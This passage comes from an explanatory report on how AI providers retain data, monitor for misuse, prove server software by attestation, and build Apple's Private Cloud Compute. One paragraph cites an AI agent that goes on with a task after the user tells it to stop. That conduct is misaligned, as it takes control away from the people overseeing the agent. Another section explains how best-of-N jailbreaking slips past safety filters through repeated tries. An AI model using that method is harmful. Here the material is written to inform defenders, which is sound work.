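Customers took it badly. Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to businesses, who works closely with Anthropic, describing an "almost allergic reaction". In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, warned companies that AI labs could take their know-how. Both men's companies would gain if customers relied less on the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they don't train on business customers' data. Some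 companies began looking at open models that they could run themselves, without sending data to an AI company. Doing so takes more engineering work and often means using a weaker model.

In a risk report published in August and quoted by Axios, Anthropic had called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but warned that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not, and on August 19 it restated its promise of zero retention for frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across many requests without showing OpenAI's staff the text.

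A day later Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. The company says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks, so the work had probably begun well before OpenAI's post. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention after all, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2.

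The temporary offer covers only a customer's own internal business applications, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it. A hospital that uses Claude through a software vendor benefits only if the vendor has agreed terms with Anthropic to pass the offer on.

Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that moving a mandatory copy is different from abolishing it. The objection is correct and also applies to OpenAI's system. Under both companies' systems, a customer can have "zero retention", meaning the AI company holds no text, while a record of the doctor's question stays in the hospital's cloud account for 30 days.

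OpenAI began offering Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. Anthropic's system reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Anthropic's help page was still describing the temporary zero-retention offer that week, so some customers were probably still waiting to move to the new system going into December.

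### Private Safety Processing, step by step

Suppose the hospital uses OpenAI with zero retention and Private Safety Processing.

1. The application sends a request and OpenAI's servers answer it. OpenAI's existing filters check that single exchange, as they did before.
2. If a filter refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to storage that the hospital rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
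3. OpenAI keeps an index that records where each item is, but no copy of the text.
4. An automated monitor reads related exchanges together and looks for a pattern of misuse.
5. If it finds one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The hospital receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides from the signal whether to act against the account. The hospital investigates with its own records, and can send some of the text to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

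The second and third steps come from Convective's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, and the rest come from OpenAI's announcement. Convective adds that when a customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record. The wording suggests that customers have to opt in to this, so a hospital that doesn't may be relying on OpenAI not to use a key that could open its records.

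Privacy is weakest during an appeal. OpenAI's staff see only that the hospital's account has raised, for example, a severe biological alert. If a toxicologist's legitimate research caused the alert, the hospital may need to share the toxicologist's prompts to prove it. Sharing them is voluntary, but losing access to the model in the middle of clinical work would be a strong incentive.

OpenAI's descriptions of the version that stores data on its own machines don't fully agree. In August it described an option, then in development, in which the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy, "so they cannot access the underlying content". Its developer documentation from November says that people will not review privately retained text "unless required by applicable law". To review text when the law requires it, OpenAI would need some way to decrypt it. Perhaps customer-held keys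 are optional here too, or perhaps OpenAI would have to ask the customer for help, a difference that would matter to a hospital's lawyers.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

In Anthropic's system, too, Claude answers a request while the usual real-time filters run. The activity data needed for monitoring then goes into the customer's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of that traffic and looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a customer's login credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff review them.

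Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

Anthropic's system seems to store more than OpenAI's. According to Convective, OpenAI saves only the exchanges that a filter or sampling rule selects, while Anthropic's monitor works on a continuous window of traffic. Storing more text makes the monitor more likely to connect pieces that look harmless separately, but leaves the customer with a larger archive to protect.

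Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and each customer has to opt in to the ones it wants. A hospital could therefore truthfully say that it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards while Anthropic still holds its text, or while Anthropic's reviewers can still open flagged conversations. An accountant or regulator checking the hospital's protections should ask about each setting.

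Anthropic is less specific than OpenAI about what it learns. It says that flags go directly to customers and that its employees don't need to review them, but its announcement doesn't define a signal sent back to the company. Anthropic presumably learns something, because its enforcement systems keep running even for customers on the temporary zero-retention terms.

Leaving the review to customers helps them comply with professional rules, which often limit who may see legal files or drug-safety reports. It also suits cases where a thief has stolen a hospital's credentials, because the hospital wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model, because a front company that received its own alerts would learn which of its activities the monitor had noticed. OpenAI's design handles this case better, since OpenAI gets a signal and can cut off the account without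 the customer's agreement. Anthropic's main protection in this case may be its choice of which organizations are eligible.

### Why a provider would want to keep the text

Best-of-N jailbreaking is one of the attacks that stay invisible in any single exchange. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one slips past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting through, and treat the attempts as independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

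1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch a similar one. Still, a filter that looks good on single requests can be poor protection against someone who keeps trying.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios another example. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each conversation on its own resembles ordinary security research. Similarly, a thief using a hospital's stolen credentials looks like the hospital until somebody compares the new activity with the old. OpenAI also cites a risk from the models themselves, such as an AI agent that continues a task after the user has told it to stop.

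These examples don't all call for stored text. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, a provider could probably count how often its filters had blocked each account and discard the prompts. Records of time, volume and location might reveal a good deal of credential theft. Houze's example is harder to catch, because a filter that checked each question separately would have no reason to flag either one, and the first would be gone by the time the second arrived. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says a system can't detect behavior over time without retaining something. Gogia thinks the two companies disagree about how much raw text a provider needs beyond the signals it derives.

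Anthropic has reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the summer, including fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks. It did not say in its announcement how many of those cases its systems would have missed without stored text. That number matters most for judging the 30-day rule, and Anthropic could probably publish it without exposing a customer or helping an attacker.

### Why customers object

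The objection from professional secrecy applies even if nothing goes wrong, because a law firm may have a duty to keep a client's documents from outsiders, and even a carefully vetted reviewer at the provider is an outsider. Customers also told Anthropic that adding another company that holds their data meant notifying all of their own customers and revising contracts.

Thieves could also steal the archive, or a court could make the provider keep it for much longer than 30 days, as one did in 2025. The provider's reason for collecting the text doesn't limit what a thief does with it, and may not limit what a litigant can request.

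Storing the text with the customer helps most with the first of these risks, because an intruder at the AI company would no longer find every customer's history in one place. It helps less with litigation, because a patient's lawyer who sues a hospital could demand the stored text, which the hospital would not have under zero retention at every step. Gogia argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A small clinic may not have people who can investigate an alert at night, as a large bank does, and it would also have a new archive to look after.

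### What a customer can check

With plain zero retention, the hospital can confirm that the setting is on for each project, and its developers can check that they use only the features it covers. They can also try to retrieve an old answer. A failed attempt shows that OpenAI's storage feature is off, but it doesn't rule out a separate log. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers confidentiality, so it may include tests of deletion, but an auditor who checks a sample could easily miss one forgotten debugging file.

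Customer-controlled storage gives the hospital more evidence and control. It can see how many records arrive and when they expire. Cloud platforms can log each time somebody reads a file or uses a key, so the hospital should be able to notice if the monitor starts reading far more than usual. If the hospital manages the keys, it can withdraw them, after which the provider should no longer be able to open the stored records. The hospital would probably lose access to the model too, but it is better off being able to enforce the provider's promise itself than only being able to sue.

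The hospital and the provider could also agree to run a drill. The hospital would send harmless test requests that the monitor should flag, then compare the alert it receives with the signal the company receives. This would test whether detection works, but a provider that knows about the drill could behave differently during it, and later signals could contain more information than those sent in the drill.

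Neither design lets the customer rule out a second copy. The request passes through the provider's servers before anything reaches the hospital's storage, and the hospital's logs cover only that storage. They would look the same if a server at OpenAI or Anthropic also wrote the prompt to a local disk. The monitor raises the same difficulty, since the hospital can see that the software fetched a record but not what it did with the text afterwards.

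Attestation and code review of the answering server and the monitor could narrow both gaps, and Tetali's talk suggests that the idea has support inside OpenAI. But OpenAI doesn't promise attestation, or an independent audit of the monitor, in its August announcement or on its public page on data controls, and Anthropic doesn't promise either in its announcement.

Both companies have written technical papers that go further than their announcements. OpenAI has published the white paper on Private Safety Processing that it promised for September, and its documentation refers customers to an appendix for the terms of Private Retention. In June Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* pointed to a paper on the threats to stored text and the controls against them. A bank negotiating with either company should look in these documents for a commitment that its own software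 can check, and ask for one in the contract if it finds none. The bank should also ask for the exact format of every signal that leaves the monitor, because a short code for category and severity can carry very little of a client's text, while a free-text summary could carry most of it.

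## Hardware attestation on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips

AI providers can offer remote attestation using commercially available hardware, rather than designing their own as Apple did. Intel and AMD sell server processors that support it, and NVIDIA has added a similar feature to its AI chips.

### How a server proves what it is running

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose entire memory is encrypted with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still starts the machine and assigns it memory, but can read only encrypted data. Intel's older SGX protected a single program, which developers had to write specially. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that confidential virtual machines removed this requirement, because ordinary software runs in them much as it would anywhere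 else.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that serves a small language model from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. If the hospital used it, a request would go as follows.

1. The virtual machine starts in stages: firmware, then the operating system's kernel, then the program that runs the model. The system computes a hash of each stage (a number that changes if the file changes) and folds it into a protected register. Engineers call this measured boot, and the final value in the register is the fingerprint.
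2. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside the virtual machine and offers the public key to customers.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the version of its own firmware, whether debugging is on, and a hash tied to the public key. The signing key belongs to that one chip, and Intel's certificates vouch for it.
4. The GPU signs a separate report on its own firmware and settings, with a key that NVIDIA's certificates vouch for. The processor and the GPU also set up an encrypted channel, so that nobody can read the data passing between them.
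5. A verifier checks both reports against the makers' certificates and issues one signed token. The prototype uses Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs.
6. The hospital's client software checks that the token's signature is genuine, that the fingerprint is on its approved list, that debugging is off, that the GPU is the expected model in a sound state, and that the public key it received matches the hash in the token.
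7. If every check passes, the client combines its own private key with the server's public key to make a session key, and encrypts the doctor's question with it. Only the virtual machine can compute the same session key. If any check fails, the client sends nothing.

The check on the public key is easy to overlook. Without it, an attacker between the hospital and the server could pass on a genuine report but substitute their own key. The hospital would then encrypt its question with that key, and the attacker could read it.

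A token lasts about five minutes, and the client reuses the session key for that long. This saves time but means the hospital's evidence can be several minutes old.

### One changed file

A toy version of measured boot shows why a small edit is enough to stop the connection. Give each file a number in place of its real hash, start the register at 0, and update it at each stage with the rule

new value = (7 × old value + file's number) mod 1000

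where "mod 1000" means keeping the last three digits. Suppose an engineer at the provider edits one settings file so that the server writes prompts to a log.

| Stage | Approved file | Register | File on the edited server | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| System settings | 305 | 189 | 627 | 511 |
| Inference program | 118 | 441 | 118 | 695 |

The inference program is identical on both servers, but the final values differ because each one depends on everything loaded before it. The edited server still produces a valid report, with a genuine chip, a good signature and a valid Intel certificate. But the hospital's client stops because its approved list contains 441 and the report contains 695. The doctor gets an error message, and the question never leaves the hospital.

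Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-384, which produces a 384-bit output. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same output. This is easy with the toy rule, because adding 1,000 to a file's number gives the same result.

The client can't tell a change to a logging setting from an urgent security fix, because both change the fingerprint. The provider therefore has to publish the new fingerprint before it updates its servers, and somebody has to review the new version. If the provider skips that step in an emergency, the hospital must choose between an unreviewed version and no service.

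### What a valid report leaves open

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the program is harmless. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI assistant inside an Amazon enclave and confirms that the right software is running. The hardware works as designed, but the owner's data isn't private from Anthropic because the assistant relies on Claude and sends prompts out of the enclave to Anthropic.

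An attestation fingerprint identifies the compiled program, not its source code, so whoever compiles the program can add something that reading the source would not reveal. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, covers three ways to close this gap. Outsiders can rebuild the program and confirm that they get an identical copy, analysts can compare the compiled program with the source, or everyone can rely on a version that a third party has built and vouched for. Identical rebuilding is the most convincing because the result doesn't depend on who does it. *OpenPcc* reports that none of the private AI designs from Apple, Google and Anthropic fully allows it.

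A fingerprint also covers only what the system measures. If a setting that turns on logging sits outside the measured files, an operator can change it without changing the fingerprint. Trail of Bits found problems of this sort in Meta's WhatsApp service. The start-up Tinfoil commits to a settings file at launch and has a small program enforce it before anything else runs.

Even the *OpenPcc* prototype may have a gap of this kind. *OpenPcc* argues that a doctored inference program would produce a different measurement, but its description of the finished client's checks on the Intel processor names only the firmware's fingerprint. If the client compares nothing else, a changed inference program on unchanged firmware would pass. The client also accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", which Gloria Z would treat as insecure as soon as the maker has patched a known flaw. A hospital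 could set a stricter rule, but would then lose its connection whenever the provider was slow to install a patch.

Attestation may also fail to show which model is answering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many different models, so that it rarely needs to change. Its fingerprint would be the same whether it loaded the model the hospital pays for or a cheaper one. To prove the model's identity, the program would also have to hash the weights and include the hash in its report. Gloria Z warns that a careless method, such as one that doesn't fix the order of the weights, could give the same hash to two models that behave differently.

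Every signature depends on the chip maker. Anyone who obtained a maker's keys could in principle sign a valid report for any software, without having the chip. Outsiders can't inspect how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA creates and stores those keys. If Intel Trust Authority verifies the report, the check is independent of the AI provider but not of Intel, which also made the processor. Requiring two roots of trust, as Apple does for its servers in Google's cloud, should prevent one dishonest maker from forging a valid report alone.

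Regulators face a further limit. A report describes one virtual machine, but the same computer can run others. Gloria Z imagines a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner hides 1% of the capacity from inspectors. The hidden share performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

and would reach 10²⁴ operations, a training limit in one proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Every report the inspectors received in that time could be truthful. Attestation is better suited to the hospital, which only needs to know about the machine that handles its own request.

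### Memory and links on NVIDIA's GPUs

Most of the work on a prompt happens on the GPU, where the protection is weaker than on the processor. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, data reaches the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it and holds it unencrypted in its private memory. *OpenPcc* states that the H100 encrypts this memory, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's description fits the H100 better. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA relies on rules that block outside access and on the difficulty of tapping connections inside the package. That is probably enough protection against a curious technician, but it doesn't support a claim that the data stays encrypted throughout.

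Models too large for one GPU create another weak point. The provider splits them across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results while generating the answer. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the direct links between GPUs carry these results unencrypted. Intermediate results can be as sensitive as the text, since researchers have reconstructed prompts from cached ones. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links.

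Neither paper tests this part of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the links as out of scope, and the *OpenPcc* prototype uses a single GPU. Both papers are therefore weaker evidence about the largest models than about small ones.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's newest protections that extracted cryptographic keys from both makers' systems. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that isn't running.

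The attack also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine around the GPU. It allowed AI workloads to run without protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks. The hospital's client would then approve the report and send the patient's details to an ordinary machine where the operator could read them. A stolen key can also sign reports for other computers, so compromising one machine can damage trust in many others.

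The attack needs physical access to a server. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). A remote hacker with no one on site can't meet these conditions, but the cloud host's own staff could, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from those staff.

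Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. They also required physical access, but they worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap recovered a key that Intel's SGX uses to sign attestations, and Battering RAM defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

Intel and AMD responded with security advisories stating that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks. SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its protections. The companies' position is defensible, because most attackers never get physical access to the server and the chips still stop a hypervisor or remote administrator from reading memory. But a provider that relies on these chips shouldn't tell customers that nobody at the data center could read their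 data.

Evidence about the building has to come from a source other than the chip, such as an auditor's opinion on locks, cameras and access lists. A cloud host could also publish the identities of the chips in its buildings, so that clients would reject reports signed by any other chip. That would stop an outsider from using a key taken from a privately owned server, but it would not stop an insider at the host. Gloria Z considers physical attacks manageable in ordinary commercial use but much more serious for a treaty, where the government under inspection may control the site.

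### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published its paper with Anthropic in June 2025, a few months before TEE.fail. The design involves a model owner such as Anthropic, a data owner such as the hospital, and a service provider such as Amazon that runs the machines. It is meant to keep the hospital's data and Anthropic's weights confidential without requiring any of the three to trust the others.

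The paper treats confidentiality and verifiability as separate goals, and a system can meet one without the other. For user data, the confidentiality goal is the equivalent of an end-to-end encrypted channel between the customer and the model. Ideally, the customer can also verify which program handles the data and that the program doesn't save or copy it. A system without that check could still keep the data confidential, but the customer would have to trust the model owner's claim that it does.

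The model owner stores the weights encrypted and gives the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. The program in the enclave sends a signed report with a temporary public key to a key server. The key server checks the report, encrypts the weights' key so that only that program can read it, and sends it back. Someone who copied the stored files could not use them.

The protection depends heavily on where the key is kept. The cloud host's own key service is the easiest choice, but the host could bypass the rule about who gets the key, and an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could rewrite it. A key server run by the model owner avoids both problems but is harder to build safely. Generating and keeping the key inside the enclave is harder still. A report on protecting weights by the research organization RAND effectively requires this for its top two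 security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Those levels also require protection against physical attacks, which the TEE.fail results make hard to claim for current Intel and AMD servers.

Anthropic's plan was more modest than the paper's. The small trusted program that loads the weights would run in a separate virtual machine, using only code that several engineers had reviewed. A security chip called a trusted platform module would record the boot process, and Anthropic's key server would check the record. This version would make theft harder for outsiders and for Anthropic's own staff, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest host, because there was no well-established way to share encrypted memory with the AI chips.

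It also gives the hospital nothing to check, since Anthropic runs the key server that determines which machines are trusted. Anthropic said it was exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run their own key servers. If the hospital or its auditor ran one, it could withhold the key from a machine it didn't recognize.

Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research" and said it was working on its own system based on the design. It doesn't appear to have since announced that the system is in use.

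### Does Anthropic's security standard cover its cloud hosts?

Five months later, Anthropic's dependence on its hosts led to a public argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set a security standard, ASL-3, for models above a certain level of risk. Anthropic described ASL-3 protections as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", and the policy listed corporate espionage teams among the threats in scope.

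Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking this rule. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold copies of Claude's weights in many ordinary data centers. An espionage team with an executive's support at one of those companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought it could extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka saw support for this argument in Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, because most of the paper's recommendations weren't standard practice in data centers.

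Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception, and that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to a May 14, 2025 policy change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. Anthropic (2026) describes that change as a minor revision to a footnote. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

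The argument then depended on who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that the threat was out of scope and cited a US government definition of insider risk that seemed to include people outside the company. Habryka answered that almost every reader would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone with access, or able to request access, to "systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that if this included the hosts' employees, the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers had imagined.

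Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and wasn't sure why the policy used the broader wording. Habryka pressed him on this, because under that reading a host's employee who can reach the machine but has no permission to see the weights would not be exempt. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would have quite a hard time stealing the weights, but wasn't confident. He said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

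Habryka has the better case on the policy's wording, which didn't tell an ordinary reader that the hosts' executives were excluded. Anthropic's two representatives relied on a definition that the policy didn't state. The practical danger is less clear. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. But neither side offered evidence that an outsider could check. Attestation with encrypted memory would have provided some evidence of protection, at least against remote access by the hosts' staff. The attacks published a month earlier suggest that this evidence would have been much weaker for an executive who can send a technician to the machine.

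Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, the company promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The old uncertainty seems to remain, since the promise builds on a standard whose scope was in dispute. For AI that can automate research, the new policy recommends that the whole industry defend against the strongest attackers, but companies bound by a credible shared safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their model weights. That exception could one day apply to Google, which hosts Claude and competes with it.

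### What customers can buy, and what it costs

Some companies already sell the kind of service that Anthropic has only sketched. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the customer's client checks the server through Intel Trust Authority and refuses to connect if the server runs unexpected code. The client encrypts requests with keys generated inside the protected environment. Cohere never holds those keys, so its load balancer handles only encrypted data.

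Cohere goes too far when it says that memory dumps and similar attacks "yield nothing useful" because data outside the processor is always encrypted. TEE.fail extracted valuable secrets from systems that encrypt memory in this way. Cohere acknowledges in the same primer that physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, remain a risk. A hospital should give that warning more weight than the claim about memory dumps.

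Google Cloud sells the parts to customers who want to build their own service. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in June that customers could preview confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs. Hopper GPUs were already generally available in Confidential Space, Google's environment for organizations that want to pool data without showing it to each other. Customers there can have Intel Trust Authority check a machine, so that Google isn't the only company vouching for its own servers. Google has also released free software that encrypts prompts on the customer's side and keeps them encrypted until they reach the protected machine. The new Blackwell machines use AMD's SEV, the older technology that SEV-SNP builds on, so a buyer should ask which protections against a hostile hypervisor are active.

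Individuals can buy similar services. Confer, a chat assistant from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, processes conversations inside trusted execution environments and lets the user's device verify the server. Tinfoil sells private access to AI models on the same principle. OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise attestation in their announcements on data retention, so a hospital that wants to run these checks today will probably have to use Cohere's models or open ones instead of GPT or Claude.

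The protections cause little slowdown where researchers have measured it. *OpenPcc* compared its system with the same service on the same machine with the protections off. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and workload, the median delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.73%, and the median output speed fell by 3.78%. In the worst case, a very short prompt processed alone, the first word took 28.9% longer. These figures are consistent with the earlier measurements on Hopper chips.

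Collecting and verifying the reports takes about two seconds, but the system does it once per token and not once per question. If N requests share a token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is roughly

2,032 / N + 1.5

which comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000. A busy service would hardly notice it. A doctor who asks one question an hour could wait the full two seconds each time, unless the server had a recent token ready.

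Purely cryptographic protection is far slower. One recent system computes on text that stays encrypted, so its users don't have to trust a chip maker's hardware, but it produces only about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight minutes.

The *OpenPcc* figures come from a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU. Frontier models run on many GPUs, and encrypting the links between them could add delays that this experiment couldn't detect. Cohere's primer gives no performance figures, and Google promises only "minimal performance impact". A provider that cites slower performance as its reason for not offering attestation on its largest models could help settle the question by publishing its own measurements.

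## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for private AI processing on servers it builds itself. Every device that uses PCC checks the servers' software before sending anything. A server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple couldn't use end-to-end encryption as it does for iMessage. Instead, it tried to build servers that can't keep or leak what they read, and to let outsiders check the result.

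Users get no notice when a request leaves their device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied the software on Apple's devices. On the macOS version they listed, proofreading and rewriting ran on the Mac, while summarizing a text or suggesting a reply to an email used PCC. They found no setting that limits Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, to local models. They also wrote that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC. This seems too strong, because they list the Mail app's automatic previews as running on the device.

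### The five requirements

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, the company's security engineers listed five requirements for the system.

Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes. In case a bug leaves something behind, the server regularly replaces the areas of memory that handle users' data. Rebooting makes anything left on the data volume unreadable. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, encrypts that volume with a random key that it changes at every start and never saves. A file that a faulty program wrote to the disk could still be readable until the next reboot.

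AI agents have made this requirement harder to define. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded a large expansion of Apple's security guide on July 7, 2026. One chapter of the expanded guide covers an agent that holds conversations and uses tools with "bounded cross-request state". An assistant that plans a trip over several messages has to remember the earlier ones. But Apple promised in 2024 to retain no user data after returning the response. For an agent, what that promise means depends on when Apple considers the conversation finished.

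Enforceable guarantees are promises enforced by technology, so users don't depend on staff following rules. Apple warns, for example, that if a load balancer decrypts traffic, an engineer who is troubleshooting could log thousands of requests. PCC's load balancers never hold the decryption keys, because the phone encrypts each request directly for the servers that will process it. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add to the approved list while the server is running.

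The ban on privileged runtime access applies to Apple's engineers, even during an outage. At most cloud services, some staff can log in with administrator rights to fix a problem, and criminals try to steal those logins. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of its servers. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only predefined log fields that Apple has reviewed can leave the machine. Working without these tools probably makes faults slower to diagnose, which may be one reason other providers haven't done the same.

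Apple assumes that a very capable attacker may take over a few servers, and its non-targetability requirement is meant to stop that attacker from choosing the victims. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components at the factory, seals the machine with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data center while an outside observer watches. It also removes information about the user from the part of the request that the load balancer reads. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, so a compromised machine can decrypt only a small share of the traffic.

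Some made-up numbers show what this does and doesn't protect. Suppose Apple ran 10,000 servers, each phone encrypted a request for 50 of them chosen at random, and an attacker controlled one. The attacker could open at most 0.5% of requests. Someone who sent 20 requests a day would send 140 in a week, and the chance that the attacker could open at least one of them would be

1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰ ≈ 50%

So a single compromised server might well expose a request from a frequent user. But the attacker couldn't target a particular person, such as a politician, and might not know who sent the request unless the text revealed it.

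Verifiable transparency means that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the same software runs in production. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a transparency log, and phones don't send data to a server unless its software's fingerprint is in the log.

### How a phone decides whether to trust a server

Suppose the doctor asks an iPhone to summarize an email about a patient. Apple and Dittmar et al. describe the following sequence.

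1. The phone proves to an Apple identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It keeps this token and doesn't repeat the step for every request.
2. The phone exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of single-use tokens. It does this through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the message, while Apple reads the message but doesn't see the address.
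3. The phone asks for servers, and the load balancer suggests a group that is likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware.
5. The phone checks each server's signed statement of the software it has loaded, and looks for that fingerprint in the public log.
6. The phone encrypts the email with a new key, then encrypts that key separately for each server that passed. A server that failed can't open the email.
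7. The phone sends the package through the relay with a single-use token attached. A gateway checks the token, and one of the approved servers decrypts the email, writes the summary and deletes the data.

When a request needs more than one server, the phone relies on the servers it has checked to check the others, which Apple calls transitive trust.

The tokens depend on blind signatures, which let Apple sign something without seeing it. In a simplified example, Apple's public numbers are 33 and 3, its private number is 7, and the phone needs a signature on token number 5. The phone picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. It sends the 7 to Apple, which calculates 7⁷, divides by 33, and sends back the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by its secret number to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by dividing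 14³, or 2,744, by 33 and confirming that the remainder is 5. Apple saw 7 and 28 when it signed the token and sees 5 and 14 when the phone uses it. It can't match the pairs, because a different secret number would have turned another token into the same 7. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

### Why a place in the log isn't enough

The phone checks that Apple has logged a release, but not that anyone outside Apple has examined it. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging its fingerprint, or sooner if it releases the related software update first. Phones could send data for up to 90 days to servers running software that no outsider had been able to study. If Apple replaced its software more often than that and always took the full 90 days to publish, researchers would see only old versions. The log would still expose Apple if it later denied having run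 a release.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes an experiment built around this weakness. In September 2026 Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a genuine iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw picture to PCC, which checks its signatures and produces the finished image. Husain and Nguyen, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, asked whether a user could know that the server wasn't also learning from the picture.

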